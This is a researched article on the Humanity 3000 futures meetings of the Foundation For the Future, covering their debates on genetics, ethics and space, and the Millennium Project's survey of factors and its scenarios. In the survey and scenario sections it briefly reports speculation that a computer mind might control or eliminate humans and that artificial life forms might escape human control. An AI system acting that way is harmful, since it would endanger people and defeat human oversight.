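# The Humanity 3000 meetings of the Foundation For the Future

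## The foundation, its thousand-year horizon and its meetings

Humanity 3000 was a series of meetings at which scientists, scholars and futurists discussed what would decide whether humanity survives the next thousand years and how it lives. The Foundation For the Future, a private body in Bellevue, Washington, near Seattle, began the series in 1999 and sponsored it. The organisers chose the guests and asked each to name "critical factors", meaning anything that could decide humanity's long-term survival or way of life. Answers ranged from genetic engineering and space settlement to ethics and population. The small meetings, including two in 1999, were called seminars. A larger symposium followed in August 2000.

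Two participants who were also critics wrote most of what can still be read about those three meetings. Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist and futurist, covered all three in a single essay. Anthony Judge, a researcher on international organisations, wrote a critique of the symposium, *Dialogue Challenges towards the Year 3000* (2000), for the website Laetus in Praesens. Both had firm opinions about how the other guests thought and talked, and on many points there is no third account to compare with theirs.

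### Kistler, Citron and their foundation

Walter Kistler (1918–2015), who supplied the money, was a Swiss physicist and inventor. Quartz produces a small electric charge when squeezed, so a crystal can measure pressure, force or acceleration. The charge is too weak to use directly, and Kistler devised an amplifier that made it usable. In 1951 he joined the American company Bell Aircraft. He applied his methods to rocket guidance there, according to the University of Illinois' *In memoriam* (2018) for a Bell colleague. He started his own instrument company in 1954, sold it in 1968 and moved to Seattle. In 1993 he co-founded Kistler Aerospace to build a reusable launch vehicle. He was also a major donor to the Pioneer Fund, founded in 1937 to promote eugenics.

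His partner in the rocket company was Bob Citron (1932–2012), an engineer who founded several organisations. According to the *Participant Biographies* in one of the foundation's own books, Citron spent 20 years with the Smithsonian Institution, where he designed and built satellite tracking stations around the world, and he ran Kistler Aerospace from 1993 to 1995. Earlier he had founded Earthwatch, which sends members of the public on scientific field expeditions, and Spacehab, which built laboratories for the Space Shuttle. Spacehab's modules flew on 19 Shuttle flights over 12 years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Memorial Board*.

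The two men set up the Foundation For the Future in 1996. The introduction to its *When SETI Succeeds* (2000) gives the foundation's purpose as the "increase and diffusion of knowledge concerning the long-term future of humanity". James Smithson's will used the words "increase and diffusion of knowledge" to describe the purpose of the Smithsonian, where Citron had worked.

Kistler was the foundation's president and benefactor, and Citron was its executive director. In 2000 the foundation listed 13 advisers, including the biologist Edward O. Wilson, the physicist Michio Kaku and Donald Johanson of the Institute of Human Origins. It held meetings, gave research grants, ran a programme for students and awarded an annual Kistler Prize, along with smaller awards for books, science teachers and documentary films. The science writer Nelson Lima wrote in *The Foundation For The Future* (about 2008)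 that an endowment was to sustain all this in perpetuity.

The foundation meant to use its endowment to continue holding symposia for the next few hundred years, and Inayatullah thought this intention made it unique. He thought the results of any one seminar mattered far less than the knowledge that would build up from one to the next. Citron died in 2012 and Kistler in 2015, and the foundation's website no longer opens. It is unclear whether the endowment still pays for meetings.

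### The meetings

The organisers had the large meeting in mind before the small ones began. On 6 March 1999, five weeks before the first seminar, Robert Muller, a former UN Assistant Secretary-General and an adviser to the foundation, wrote to Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, with advice for the new millennium. He mentioned in passing that the foundation would bring "the world's 100 best futurologists and evolutionary scientists" to Seattle in 2000, in time to issue a report for the General Assembly's millennium session. Muller had just finished a list of 2,000 ideas for a better world, and he promised to write a thousand more because the foundation looked as far as the year 3000. Gillian Sorensen replied for Annan on 17 March, thanking Muller for the letter but not mentioning the conference.

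The surviving accounts give dates for six meetings:

- 11–14 April 1999, Seattle: the first seminar.
- 31 July–1 August 1999, Kamuela, Hawaii: a "Knowledge Workshop" for 16 people on what contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation would do to human culture.
- 26–29 September 1999: the second seminar.
- August 2000, Seattle: the symposium.
- 30 March–1 April 2007, Bellevue: a workshop on energy over the next thousand years.
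- 3–5 June 2008, Paris: a seminar called "Future of Planet Earth", which the foundation ran jointly with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

The exact days of the symposium are uncertain. Inayatullah, who calls the dates of individual meetings "quite inconsequential", gives 13–26 August, while Judge gives only the month. Each seminar had lasted four days, so 13–16 August seems more likely than a two-week meeting, but this is a guess based only on length. Judge is inconsistent about the seminars, dating them to April and September 1999 in his opening lines and later referring to one in August 1999. Inayatullah mentions no report to the UN and gives no attendance figure for the symposium, so Muller's figure of a hundred thinkers remains only a planned number.

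Symposium participants wrote short statements. Judge's statement, *Critical Factors for the Long-term Survival of Humanity* (2000), opens with the question of which factors are most critical. During the sessions, artists drew the discussion and staff recorded it for transcription. Teachers and students sat in as observers, which Judge thought worked very well. He also congratulated the foundation on admitting a dog, Annie, with her own participant's badge.

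The Hawaii workshop is the best documented of the early meetings, because the foundation turned it into a book. Its organiser, Allen Tough of the University of Toronto, and the astronomer Jill Tarter had met Kistler and Citron in Melbourne in October 1998 to align the workshop's goals with the foundation's. The workshop dealt with the decades and centuries after a dialogue with another civilisation begins, rather than the first shock of discovery. The 16 participants discussed six topics, including the practical information humanity might receive, changes in how people see themselves, joint projects with other civilisations, and harmful effects. Most were scientists or scholars of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), but a Buddhist priest and a landscape painter also took part. One participant, John Billingham, reported the workshop's conclusions to a large conference on life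 in the universe, which opened at the same hotel immediately afterwards.

By 2007 the meetings had narrower subjects. The Millennium Project, a futures research network that had worked with the foundation on a survey of long-range factors, announced an energy workshop as part of the "Humanity 3000 program series". The futurist David Houle attended as an observer and described it in *An Amazing Conference on Energy* (2007), a post on his blog Evolution Shift. The foundation had invited 15 physicists and energy experts, with about as many observers, and asked them to consider energy sources over the rest of the century, the next few centuries and the full thousand years.

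The Paris seminar of 2008 is the largest of the later meetings on record. IUPAC's *Future of Planet Earth* (2009), a notice from the international chemistry union, reports that 19 scholars from five continents met at UNESCO's headquarters to consider which critical factors might most affect the planet's long-term future. Humanity 3000 asked the same question about humanity. UNESCO's Division of Ecological and Earth Sciences co-sponsored the seminar, which was part of the UN's International Year of Planet Earth. Neither IUPAC's notice nor the library record for the foundation's volume of proceedings, also titled *Future of Planet Earth*, mentions Humanity 3000, so the seminar was probably part of the foundation's wider work and not held under that name.

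There were almost certainly more than six meetings. A biography of Sesh Velamoor, the foundation's director of programmes, on the book site Everand mentions several hundred scholars and themes including water, climate change, demographics and humans in space. Most of these themes don't match any meeting on the list.

### The publications

The transcripts of the 1999 seminars and the 2000 symposium ought to be the main record, and they are the hardest part of it to find. Judge confirms that the foundation paid for full transcription of the formal sessions. He adds that some participants found the resulting volumes "difficult to penetrate", and that the symposium could make little use of what the two seminars had produced. A web search turns up no copy of these volumes. Other publications are easier to get:

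- *When SETI Succeeds: The Impact of High-Information Contact* (July 2000), which Tough edited, is the book of the Hawaii workshop. It has a long report on the discussions by Albert Harrison and Steven Dick, Billingham's summary, 13 short statements that participants wrote beforehand, and 11 longer papers. Tough's website offers the whole book as a free download.
- *Future of Planet Earth* (2009) runs to 358 pages and contains transcripts of all the Paris presentations and the discussions that followed them. UNESCO's online library holds it.
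- The Millennium Project's *Millennium 3000 Scenarios* (2000) are four imagined histories of the next thousand years, which the project published in cooperation with the foundation. The Kurzweil Library, a website on technology and the future, has them.
- Inayatullah (2012), in *Humanity 3000*, an article in the journal *Foresight*, compares methods for forecasting 500 to 1,000 years ahead. He based it on a report he had written for the foundation.

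The two books of proceedings come from specialised meetings, on extraterrestrials and on the Earth sciences. Readers today have to rely on Inayatullah and Judge for the general meetings of 1999 and 2000.

### Why look a thousand years ahead?

Few people plan even a century ahead, and Inayatullah concedes that a thousand-year view is easy to dismiss as irrelevant. He defends it on the grounds that it changes which questions people ask. Over a thousand years, the survival of the species gains importance relative to any one person's troubles, so it becomes easier to ask what matters most. Large patterns of biological and civilisational change also become visible. And because present assumptions are unlikely to last that long, anyone who tries the exercise has to examine them.

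None of this requires the forecast to be right, and the Millennium Project defends its scenarios on the same grounds. Its *2012 State of the Future* (2012) presents them as a way to notice which present factors deserve more attention because they could affect long-term survival, and disclaims any attempt to describe what will happen by the year 3000.

Graham Molitor, one of the foundation's advisers, was bolder. In *Can We Imagine the Far Future* (2003), a reposted television discussion unconnected with the meetings, he argued that history proceeds step by step and that its next stages are easy to discern. Apparent breaks in the pattern, he said, "simply indicate that people haven't done their homework". On this basis he projected that the average man would weigh 180 to 210 pounds in the year 3000.

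Bruce Murray, a former director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, replied that past averages are a poor guide to the future because humans are now filling the Earth and beginning to alter it, which happens only once in the planet's history. Gregory Stock of UCLA, who had taken part in Humanity 3000, pointed out that people might need only a few decades to make serious changes to their own genes. If so, projecting a body-weight trend over ten centuries means assuming that human bodies will stay fundamentally the same. Molitor's method works only if the forces behind a trend persist, and he gave no reason to think they would. The objection does not undermine Inayatullah's more modest case, because he never claimed to know what the year 3000 will be like.

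He warned, though, of three problems that arise when people try to picture it. The longer the span, the more their unspoken values shape the picture, until the future they call probable is the one they prefer, and they appeal to science or civilisation to hide the difference. Their conversation also returns to current issues, such as overpopulation and the environment. Finally, they draw their answers from the latest scientific discoveries, which in 1999 and 2000 meant genetics and artificial intelligence.

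The meetings offer some evidence for the last two. At the second seminar, the geneticist Leroy Hood said that humanity was in the midst of the grandest revolution in its history, by which he meant genetics. The mapping of the human genome was then close to completion. At the end of the 2007 energy workshop, Citron said that in ten years of the foundation's conferences this was the first at which discussion kept returning to the next hundred years. According to Houle, the experts agreed unanimously that humanity risked extinction unless the world turned to new renewable energy within the century. Dennis Bushnell, chief scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center, was among the most emphatic, to judge from Houle's later interview with him on Evolution Shift. This may be the drift Inayatullah had warned of, though a group that starts from the thousand-year question and concludes that the next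 few decades will settle it has arguably answered the question. Citron's remark also suggests that the earlier meetings had kept to the long view better than Inayatullah feared.

The first warning is harder to test because hidden values are hard to see, and it may apply to Inayatullah's own forecast. He considers four possible world orders and judges that a world government sheltering small, self-reliant cultures is quite possible in the very long term. As an advocate of many ways of knowing, he would probably welcome that outcome.

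He reports that most participants doubted that anyone can know the future a thousand years out. They thought that there are too many factors, including some nobody has thought of, and that no one can say which "wild cards" (unlikely events with very large effects) deserve attention. The novelist Frederik Pohl was more hopeful and held that science fiction had already given real insight into the next thousand years. Inayatullah was more doubtful than most. He argued that what counts as knowledge changes from age to age, so one generation's complete science may look like magic or illusion to another, and that new discoveries can enlarge the unknown as well as shrink it.

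He kept this view in the 2012 article and turned it into advice for long-range forecasters. They should combine several methods, study as many years of the past as they mean to look ahead, and pay most attention to the ruptures that change how people know the world. For a thousand-year forecast, that means studying history from around the year 1000.

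## What participants disagreed about in 1999 and 2000

Inayatullah lists the themes of the three general meetings near the start of his essay:

- The first seminar, in April 1999, covered space exploration, global ethics and human enhancement, and included a debate over whether evolution has a direction or is random.
- The second seminar, that September, had three debates. Is there one science or many? Are population growth and "dysgenics" (the contested claim that inherited abilities decline because less able people have more children) a problem, or a symptom of world inequality? And will technology matter more in the long run than encounters with "the Other", meaning anyone or anything that people see as unlike themselves?
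- The symposium of August 2000 covered global ethics, science and technology, and sustainability. It closed with a debate over whether humanity would evolve towards a brighter future or whether imperialism, racism, environmental damage and failing governments would bring on a worldwide catastrophe.

The second seminar settled none of its three debates. Arguments are hard to follow from one meeting to the next because Inayatullah mixes remarks from all three meetings with quotations from books, and often leaves it unclear where a speaker said something. He also took part in the arguments and appears in his own essay in the third person, so the division of speakers into camps is partly his own.

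### Remaking humans and minds

Germ-line engineering means changing genes in eggs, sperm or embryos, so that descendants inherit the change. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, thought this inheritance made it a landmark in human history, and perhaps in the history of life, because people were starting to take control of their own evolution. Leroy Hood expected three steps within a generation: preventing genetic disease, then enhancing healthy people, then "genetic recreation". After reporting Hood's talk, Inayatullah describes a future in which parents would watch a simulation of a child's life, including illnesses, as if it were a film, and some would choose abortion because of what they saw. Human intelligence would rise, and a new species might appear. At the first seminar, one genetic engineer, who had left the United States because some research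 was illegal there, said somebody had probably already cloned a human being, though Inayatullah records no evidence for this.

The same discussion covered artificial minds. The futurist James Dator asked how long it would be before software made judicial decisions. Walter Truett Anderson, who had written a book on the future of the self, expected people to change their idea of where a self begins and ends. Inayatullah imagined a world of cyborgs, robots, animals with human genes and possibly beings engineered to be slaves. He quotes the complexity researcher Doyne Farmer, from a 1992 book, on the artificial life that might succeed humans. If humans create it badly, Farmer wrote, their successors may be "cold and malevolent", but if they do it well, later beings may remember humanity mainly for having created them.

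Participants disagreed about whether the human genome was too complicated to alter safely. Stock said that advances in computing would let people manage the complexity. Inayatullah was not persuaded, because he thought that any attempt to engineer life or society has side effects, and that "there is no free experiment". Computers can help with the effects that researchers know to look for, but they help less with an effect that appears only when the altered children have grown up and may already have passed it on. The neurobiologist Terrence Deacon spoke of a "simulation imperative", which Inayatullah took as a duty to work out the consequences of an intervention before making it. That seems sensible, but the accuracy of a simulation depends on the biology used to build it.

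Other participants thought the geneticists had picked the wrong subject. The futurist Clement Bezold thought the crucial matter was how people treat others, human or android, and he cared more about whether humanity thrives than whether it survives. The philosopher Ashok Gangadean asked whether people could get past self-centred thinking and hold a real dialogue between civilisations. Barbara Marx Hubbard, who ran the Foundation for Conscious Evolution, hoped that the internet, travel and inner change would together produce a shared planetary consciousness.

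The objection concerns what decides whether the result of genetic enhancement is good, not whether enhancement will happen. Inayatullah himself expected it to happen on current trends. Meng Kin Lim, an aerospace physician from Singapore, gave the most practical version of the objection. He drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements largely by how they treat the worst off, to argue that social equality had to remain the first principle in any attempt to raise human intelligence. Others pointed out that richer societies could develop human potential without genetic changes, by meeting everyone's basic needs.

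Between the second seminar and the symposium, Inayatullah (2000) gave a talk to students at the University of Queensland, *Great Issues of the New Century*. He said critics feared that a taste for perfection could lead societies to marginalise or discard people, or whole races, with unwanted traits. Lim's principle would guard against some of this, but only if governments enforced it.

The first seminar's debate over the direction of evolution was partly a confusion over words. Most of the scientists held that evolution has no direction, and their opponents replied that humans already intervene in it. Both can be right, because a species that learns to edit genes can give evolution a goal it lacked for billions of years, though this leaves open who chooses the goal.

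### Kaku's train and Laszlo's two kinds of evolution

Inayatullah thought that the physicist Michio Kaku and the systems theorist Ervin Laszlo stated the two sides most clearly at the symposium. Kaku argued that genetics and artificial intelligence would make the future dramatically better for everyone, with new products, more wealth, and a global culture and system of government. He said people could join in these changes "or forever be left behind".

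Laszlo divided human development into two phases. He argued that it had so far been "extensive", meaning that societies grew by control, conquest and colonisation. The next phase had to be "intensive", with people cooperating and communicating better with one another and with nature. Judge also recalls this talk and adds that Laszlo counted comprehension among the challenges of the new phase.

Laszlo thought some of the communication would be extra-sensory. At least one participant, Jo Coates, found any talk of psychic or spiritual consciousness ridiculous. There is no good evidence that people can communicate this way, but the case for cooperation does not depend on it. A bigger gap is that Inayatullah's summary includes no account of how Laszlo expected conquering societies to become cooperative. The sociologist Wendell Bell addressed this question more fully. He wanted a culture of peace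 and institutions to support it, with reconciliation starting in families and school playgrounds and extending to the United Nations.

Kaku's critics at the symposium complained that he had described one future and closed off the rest, but he was less one-sided in print. Kaku's central claim in his 1997 book *Visions* is that humans are turning from observers of nature into its masters, able to manipulate matter, life and intelligence. But Kirkus Reviews noted that he also examined nightmares such as robot killing machines and a revived eugenics movement, and that he hoped for a planetary society "if all goes well". The reviewer for Physics World raised a different objection, close to Laszlo's, that social and economic factors often shape the future far more than science and technology do, and are harder to predict.

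Laszlo didn't reject technology either. *Macroshift* (Laszlo, 2001) appeared the year after the symposium. Its publisher described new technologies as a "double-edged sword" and pointed to the environmental damage from power plants and mechanised farming. The book has chapters on living with diversity and on adopting a planetary ethic. So both men hoped for a more united world. Kaku expected science and wealth to bring it about, whereas Laszlo thought that people would use the same tools for conquest unless they changed how they behaved.

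Inayatullah sympathized with Laszlo and later explained why at more length in *Epistemes and the Long Term Future* (Inayatullah, 2002). He argues that most forecasts add fantastic new machines to a world whose basic ideas stay the same. He calls these basic ideas an "episteme", the limits of what people in a given age can know or take to be real. When an episteme changes, people want different things and build different technologies.

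One of his examples comes from the Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar, who thought that workers, warriors, intellectuals and merchants dominate society in turn, in a repeating cycle. Under this scheme, today's global market would give way to a globalisation of labour, then to a disciplined military society that would probably expand into space, then to an age of religious and philosophical ideas, and eventually to another age of commerce.

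This is a fair warning to anyone who, like Kaku, projects from current science, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Sarkar's cycle is itself a projection from the past, and Inayatullah sets it beside rival schemes, including the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's theory that societies swing between devotion to truth and devotion to pleasure and wealth. He grants that the laws of social change are "soft" and that history never repeats itself exactly, so it is hard to say which pattern, if any, will hold for a thousand years.

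### One science or several?

Robert Shapiro, a chemist who wrote about genetics and the origin of life, argued that science is universal and objective, so there is no feminist, Islamic or Buddhist science. He thought sociologists would in time give up political criticism and sociology would become a science of behaviour. He also held that people who did not care for science were free to leave it alone.

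Ziauddin Sardar, a critic and philosopher of science, disagreed. He had long advocated an Islamic science, meaning research guided by concepts such as unity and trusteeship. He believed that civilisations ask different questions about nature because they have different problems, which Shapiro could have accepted without changing his position. But Sardar also held that there are several ways of knowing what is real.

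Sardar was not defending scripture against biology. In a 2006 lecture, summarised in Hampshire College's *Islam and science*, he called himself an "evolutionist", opposed creationism and rejected attempts to find scientific theories in the Qur'an.

Participants also disagreed about the place of values in science. The cosmologist Brian Swimme granted that science can lead to awe but, in Inayatullah's account, saw it as generally value-free. The biologist Elisabet Sahtouris (Planetwork's *Elisabet Sahtouris* confirms that she took part in the meetings) expected a new science that would be open about its values and put consciousness at the root of reality. Many of the social scientists said value-free science is impossible. Inayatullah agreed but did not want to abandon rigour or empirical truth. He wanted ethics and other ways of knowing to be part of science from the start.

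He also argued that the survival of the species depends on dissent, so people should resist any system of thought that becomes dominant, including science. Many of the scientists objected. They welcomed challenges to religion and criticism of the misuse of science, but would not accept criticism of its method. Inayatullah concluded that the disagreement could not be resolved, because each side was defending a founding myth.

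That seems too pessimistic. Values affect which research gets funded and how people use the results, and a defender of objective science can admit this. It is harder to show that another way of knowing can establish something about the physical world that scientific testing would miss or deny. One good example would have greatly helped Sardar's case, but Inayatullah's essay does not contain one.

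### A global ethics

Yersu Kim, who had directed UNESCO's project on global ethics, wanted governments and peoples to negotiate a shared ethical framework soon. Otherwise, he thought, "Saturday night laboratories" would go on creating the future out of society's sight. Some participants objected that science is an objective process and that ethics should come afterwards. Kim's example is a strong reply to them, at least for germ-line engineering, because a child may already have been born with the genetic change by the time anyone considers the ethics.

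A few others feared that global ethics would lead to a world government that took away individual freedoms. The fear had a basis, because Kim wanted society to have regulatory oversight of laboratories, and regulation that works everywhere needs some authority to back it. But agreed principles don't govern anyone by themselves, and the world already has many declarations that nobody enforces. Inayatullah foresaw a world government and suggested in his Queensland talk that it might arrive as early as the medium term.

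Participants who wanted a global ethics disagreed about what to base it on. The historian Howard Didsbury proposed starting from the dos and don'ts of the great religions. Dator objected forcefully that humanity's past cannot help with the problems new life forms will create, and asked for a flexible, future-oriented ethics. Clement Chang, the founding president of Tamkang University in Taiwan, recommended the Confucian middle way, in which society becomes neither too scientific nor too religious. Judge suggested that a workable global ethics might resemble a "strange attractor", a term from chaos theory for a pattern that a system keeps tracing without ever exactly repeating itself. He preferred this to a "laundry list of legalese", but did not specify what conduct it would require.

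Dator's objection is the most interesting of these, but it is only half right. The principle that slavery is wrong already covers Inayatullah's engineered slaves, provided that they count as persons. Old moral codes are weakest on who counts as a person, because the people who wrote them never had to decide whether a robot or a partly human animal was one. Didsbury's religious rules could therefore supply much of the content of a global ethics, but would leave open whom it protects.

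### Leaving the planet

Space settlement caused less argument. Allen Tough gave commercial, idealistic and survival reasons for it, and Shapiro imagined a sanctuary in space where some people might survive a disaster such as a nuclear winter. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick added that if humans find nobody else out there, it may be their destiny to spread.

Judge was unenthusiastic about space colonies. He wrote that the people keenest on them showed little interest in how several thousand people would get along inside one. Researchers could study this fairly cheaply in closed communities on Earth, but he thought that enthusiasts avoided and belittled such work, and that the designers of Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, had left it out. He found it ironic that colonies might fail for social reasons, having never grown beyond a military style of organisation. An experiment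 on Earth could not reproduce everything, since volunteers know that they can leave, but it could expose bad arrangements before anyone's life depended on them. The argument that colonies would help humanity survive also depends on their holding together for generations.

### Voting for a critical factor

Before the symposium, the foundation sent participants a list of questions. Based on the headings in Judge's statement, it seems to have asked them to name the most critical factors, describe where these were heading, and set out the problems and opportunities. It apparently also asked them to propose two or three topics for small groups, say what their own field might achieve in a thousand years, and give a vision of the whole period in three to five lines. Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society answered the same questions for a Humanity 3000 meeting of uncertain date. OConnor reposted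 his statement in *Michael Shermer*, a thread on the forum BookTalk.

Shermer's and Judge's answers have little in common. Shermer's factors were teaching people how to think, scientific literacy, and the spread of political and economic freedom. Judge wanted new forms of dialogue suited to deep disagreement, social experiments as serious as those in science, and simpler ways of living. Political charters would be "sing-able" in his thousand-year vision.

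Participants at the symposium discussed a limited set of themes in groups, then voted three times to narrow six issues to three, then two, then one. Neither Judge nor Inayatullah names the winning issue. Inayatullah does not mention the votes, and he concludes that the meetings showed leading thinkers were far from agreeing on the critical factors.

Judge's main complaint was that participants had voted out the theme most concerned with handling diversity. The theme had already been reduced to a label that did not reflect what the group proposing it had discussed. He found it ironic that people who disagreed so much had voted to drop the question of how to deal with disagreement.

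His second point was that controlling a spacecraft means keeping all the systems it depends on ready, including those the crew doesn't need at the moment. "Who would design a space craft control system by vote?" he asked. His argument rests on Ashby's law, the principle in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to counter. A society that faces six different kinds of trouble with only one response will fail to counter some of them.

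The law applies only if someone intends to be guided by the winning factor alone, which is different from choosing a top priority. Judge accepted that adversarial debate can be useful for setting immediate priorities. He also acknowledged that the organisers had to limit the themes because they had too few rooms and too little microphone time. A foundation that has brought people from around the world for a few days can reasonably want a definite result.

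Judge, too, had made up his mind beforehand. His statement for the symposium argued against expecting universal agreement on any single factor, so his criticism was more than a reaction to losing a vote. For the same reason, no procedure ending in one factor was likely to satisfy him.

Successive votes can also eliminate the option with the broadest support, a problem Judge does not raise. Suppose that 30 people choose among three themes, and the theme with the fewest first choices drops out. Eleven put technology first and diversity second, ten put ethics first and diversity second, and nine put diversity first. Diversity drops out, even though it would have beaten technology by 19 votes to 11 and ethics by 20 to 10 in two-way votes. Many people might rank a theme about getting along with other views second, but Judge does not give the vote counts or say how many votes each person had, so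 there is no way to know whether this happened in Seattle.

The organisers could have avoided this with little effort by asking every participant to score all six themes. The foundation would still have had a winner, and it would also have had a record of how close the other themes came and how sharply participants disagreed.

Judge complained that nobody at the symposium could turn the 1999 transcripts into maps of the earlier arguments to guide the new discussion. He blamed the format, since a transcript preserves the order in which people spoke but does little to show how their points connect. The artists' drawings might have helped, but participants took little part in making them and hardly referred to them during sessions. The foundation had considered building a database of ideas from the transcripts, and Judge urged it to add conceptual maps that software could analyse in more than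 two dimensions. He also suggested borrowing from Wagner, who used about a hundred recurring musical themes in the *Ring* cycle to keep track of a complicated story.

Some of this was impractical, and he never showed how a meeting run this way would reach a decision. He admitted that it was "far from clear" to him what should or could be done to draw everything together. A simpler remedy would have been for an editor to use the eleven months between the second seminar and the symposium to write a short guide to the main disagreements and the reasons on each side. Participants could then have started from the arguments that the second seminar had left open.

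## The survey of factors that could shape the year 3000

Participants at the symposium chose one factor by voting out the others. The Millennium Project had earlier asked a panel to rate each of 19 factors that might affect human life over the next thousand years. This was its Millennium 3000 survey of 1999–2000, run in cooperation with the foundation. The project's co-directors, Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon, then used the panel's comments to write six scenarios. Gordon was best known for developing forecasting methods. In his tribute *A great gentle Giant has left us*, Glenn (2024) credits Gordon with contributing more to the methodology of futures research than anyone else in history.

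### How the survey worked

The fullest account of the survey is the Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012), which reprints the questionnaires and many of the answers. Some of the factors came from statements by seminar participants, and the rest from the project's own earlier work. The panel consisted of seminar participants, people recommended by the project's regional branches and other institutes, and others the project found through internet searches and reading. It was not meant to represent the public. In *The AC-UNU Millennium Project*, a talk at a Stanford colloquium in 2000, Glenn said of the project's panels that "we're not interested in the middle of the bell curve".

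Panellists had until 1 September 1999 to email their answers. They gave each factor three ratings, then described where it was heading, what milestones to expect after 100, 500 and 1,000 years, and which unlikely consequences deserved attention. The suggested length was a sentence or two per question, but the written answers came to about 100 pages.

Participants at the second seminar saw the results later that month. Glenn and Gordon then drafted the scenarios and sent them to the panel along with the ratings, asking for corrections and comments by 15 March 2000. Panellists could also comment again on the factors, but the published ratings are from the first round.

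The number of participants is unclear. Glenn (2000), in *Millennium Project's draft scenarios for the next 1000 years*, describes a panel of "100 advanced thinkers". The study's introduction refers to a list of members, but its table of contents doesn't include one, and a search of the appendices found no response rate. Most of the average ratings fit a group of roughly 40. An average of 4.163, for example, is what 43 people would produce if their ratings added up to 179. If Glenn's 100 were the people invited, fewer than half probably answered a typical question.

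### The ratings

Panellists rated each factor from 1 to 5 on three scales:

- Plausibility: how likely the factor is to influence the human condition in a thousand years, from "almost impossible" to "absolutely certain".
- Importance: how deeply it would affect humanity as a whole if it did occur, from trivial to overwhelming.
- Scope for intervention: how far policy or money could change its course, from not at all to entirely. The study's tables label this "priority".

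Glenn and Gordon multiplied each factor's three averages to get an index with a maximum of 125. Human-environment dynamics, meaning the interactions among population, resources and the rest of civilisation, scored highest at 70.1 (4.114 × 4.163 × 4.095). Only three of the 19 factors scored below 27, the index for a factor with an average of 3 on every scale.

| Rank | Factor | Plausibility | Importance | Scope for intervention | Index |
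|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-environment dynamics | 4.114 | 4.163 | 4.095 | 70.1 |
| 2 | Human genetic engineering | 4.302 | 3.951 | 4.098 | 69.7 |
| 3 | Abundant safe energy | 3.753 | 4.250 | 4.341 | 69.2 |
| 4 | Nanotechnology | 4.311 | 3.814 | 3.930 | 64.6 |
| 5 | Appropriate forms of governance | 3.091 | 4.429 | 4.000 | 54.8 |
| 16 | A global ethical system | 2.930 | 3.100 | 3.525 | 32.0 |
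| 17 | Extraterrestrial contact | 2.359 | 3.876 | 2.811 | 25.7 |
| 18 | Effective immortality | 2.643 | 2.825 | 2.825 | 21.1 |
| 19 | Communication with other species | 2.425 | 2.744 | 3.051 | 20.3 |

The published table lists the fifth factor as "Forms of Movement", which is almost certainly a mistake, because the entry is numbered 6 and the sixth question was about governance.

Global ethics ranked only 16th, although it was a main theme of the first seminar and would be again at the symposium. The panel rated only space migration, immortality and communication with other species as less important. The wording of the questions may have contributed. The question on governance listed social equity, order and peace, along with preventing poverty, terrorism and war, so anyone who rated it low would have seemed to be calling peace unimportant. The question on ethics mentioned only "values and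 principles generally accepted".

The survey had no separate factor for artificial intelligence, which came up mainly under "conscious technology", the ninth-ranked factor. This meant merging artificial intelligence with nanotechnology, genetic engineering and other fields to produce technologically augmented people, until there was no sharp line between technology and consciousness. "Increasing intelligence", which ranked sixth, meant people becoming better at dealing with unexpected problems, individually and together. Neither definition covers machines that act independently of humans, but some panellists raised the possibility. One wrote that a computer mind might begin to control human beings and perhaps eliminate them. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow to Artificial General Intelligence Governance* (2021) later examined artificial general intelligence separately,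 putting 22 questions to 55 leaders in the field.

### How much does the ranking mean?

The top three factors are less than one point apart, too close to rank reliably. Judging by the average, about 44 people rated the plausibility of human-environment dynamics. If just two of them had rated it one point lower, genetic engineering would have come first.

The arithmetic is also questionable. Multiplying the ratings treats a 4 as exactly twice a 2, but the ratings only put answers in order. The step from "maybe" to "reasonably plausible" may not be as large as the step from "almost certain" to "absolutely certain". In practice this affects the gaps between factors more than their order. Adding the three averages, which also assumes equal steps, puts all 19 factors in the same order as multiplying them. But human-environment dynamics scores more than twice as much as global ethics on the index,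 and only about 30% more when the averages are added. The index therefore doesn't show that the panel thought human-environment dynamics was twice as important.

Averages also hide disagreement. If one person gives a factor 5 on every scale and another gives it 1, the averages are all 3 and the index is 27, the same as if both had given it 3. The written answers show disagreements about this wide. On humanity's ability to avoid the effects of abrupt climate change, one panellist wrote that only "hubris" supported the idea of human control. Another expected complete control of the weather, because energy use growing at 2.9% a year would give humanity ten times the power of the world's weather system by about 2300. That is more than half the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth, so using it here would itself cause a climate problem. The average plausibility score for this factor was 2.844,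 which matches neither view.

The scale for intervention changes the order too. Without it, major climate change rises from seventh to fifth, governance falls from fifth to seventh, and nanotechnology overtakes safe energy. Whether to include it depends on the ranking's purpose, because where money could help matters to a foundation deciding what to fund but has little to do with which factors will shape the year 3000.

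A more serious problem is that the list mixes developments that may happen with goals that people may fail to reach. Control over forces able to destroy humanity had the second-highest importance score, 4.341, behind only governance. It ranked eighth in the index, partly because the panel doubted that humanity would achieve it and gave it a plausibility score of 2.891. The study's stated aim was to draw attention to present factors that could affect long-term survival, and for that purpose such doubt should raise a factor's rank rather than lower it. The separate scores for importance and intervention are therefore more useful than the index.

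### The six scenarios

Glenn and Gordon wrote three scenarios each. They were not trying to predict the year 3000, and the study's foreword disclaims any "pretense" of doing so. They chose topics that seemed to touch on most of the factors the panel considered crucial. Four of the scenarios are fairly simple:

- In "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix", by Glenn, terrorism with radioactive waste sets off small nuclear wars, and engineered poisons and disease do the rest. Humans die out by the twenty-fourth century, leaving behind artificial life forms that they had built to manage food, water and energy.
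- "It's About Time", by Gordon, is a lecture on the history of time travel. People first live in recreations of past eras, then reach the future by flying at close to the speed of light, and in the year 3000 are still working on travel to the past.
- In "The Great Divides", by Glenn, humanity splits into people who reject much advanced technology and people who merge with it. The second group creates artificial life forms that nobody controls.
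- In "ETI Disappoints after Nine Centuries", by Gordon, a long search finds no extraterrestrial intelligence. The growing belief that humans are alone revives religion and starts a project to leave Earth.

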